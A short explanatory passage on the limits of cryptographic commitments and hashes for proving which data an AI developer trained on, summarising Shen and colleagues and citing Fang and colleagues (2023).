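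A commitment also doesn't prove that the developer trained only on the listed data. To prove that, the developer would have to show that every training step used only the committed data. Shen and colleagues list possible approaches, including mathematical proofs of each step and sealed hardware that certifies what it ran. They treat these as research directions, and they cite Fang and colleagues (2023), whose title describes an existing scheme as "currently more broken than you think".

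Hashes also match only exact copies. If a developer removes a page's footer before training, the developer's hash won't match the one the page's author computes from the original, and the proof would wrongly show the article as absent. Shen and colleagues therefore think that cryptographic methods may work mainly for items with a single exact form, such as metadata and training dates.
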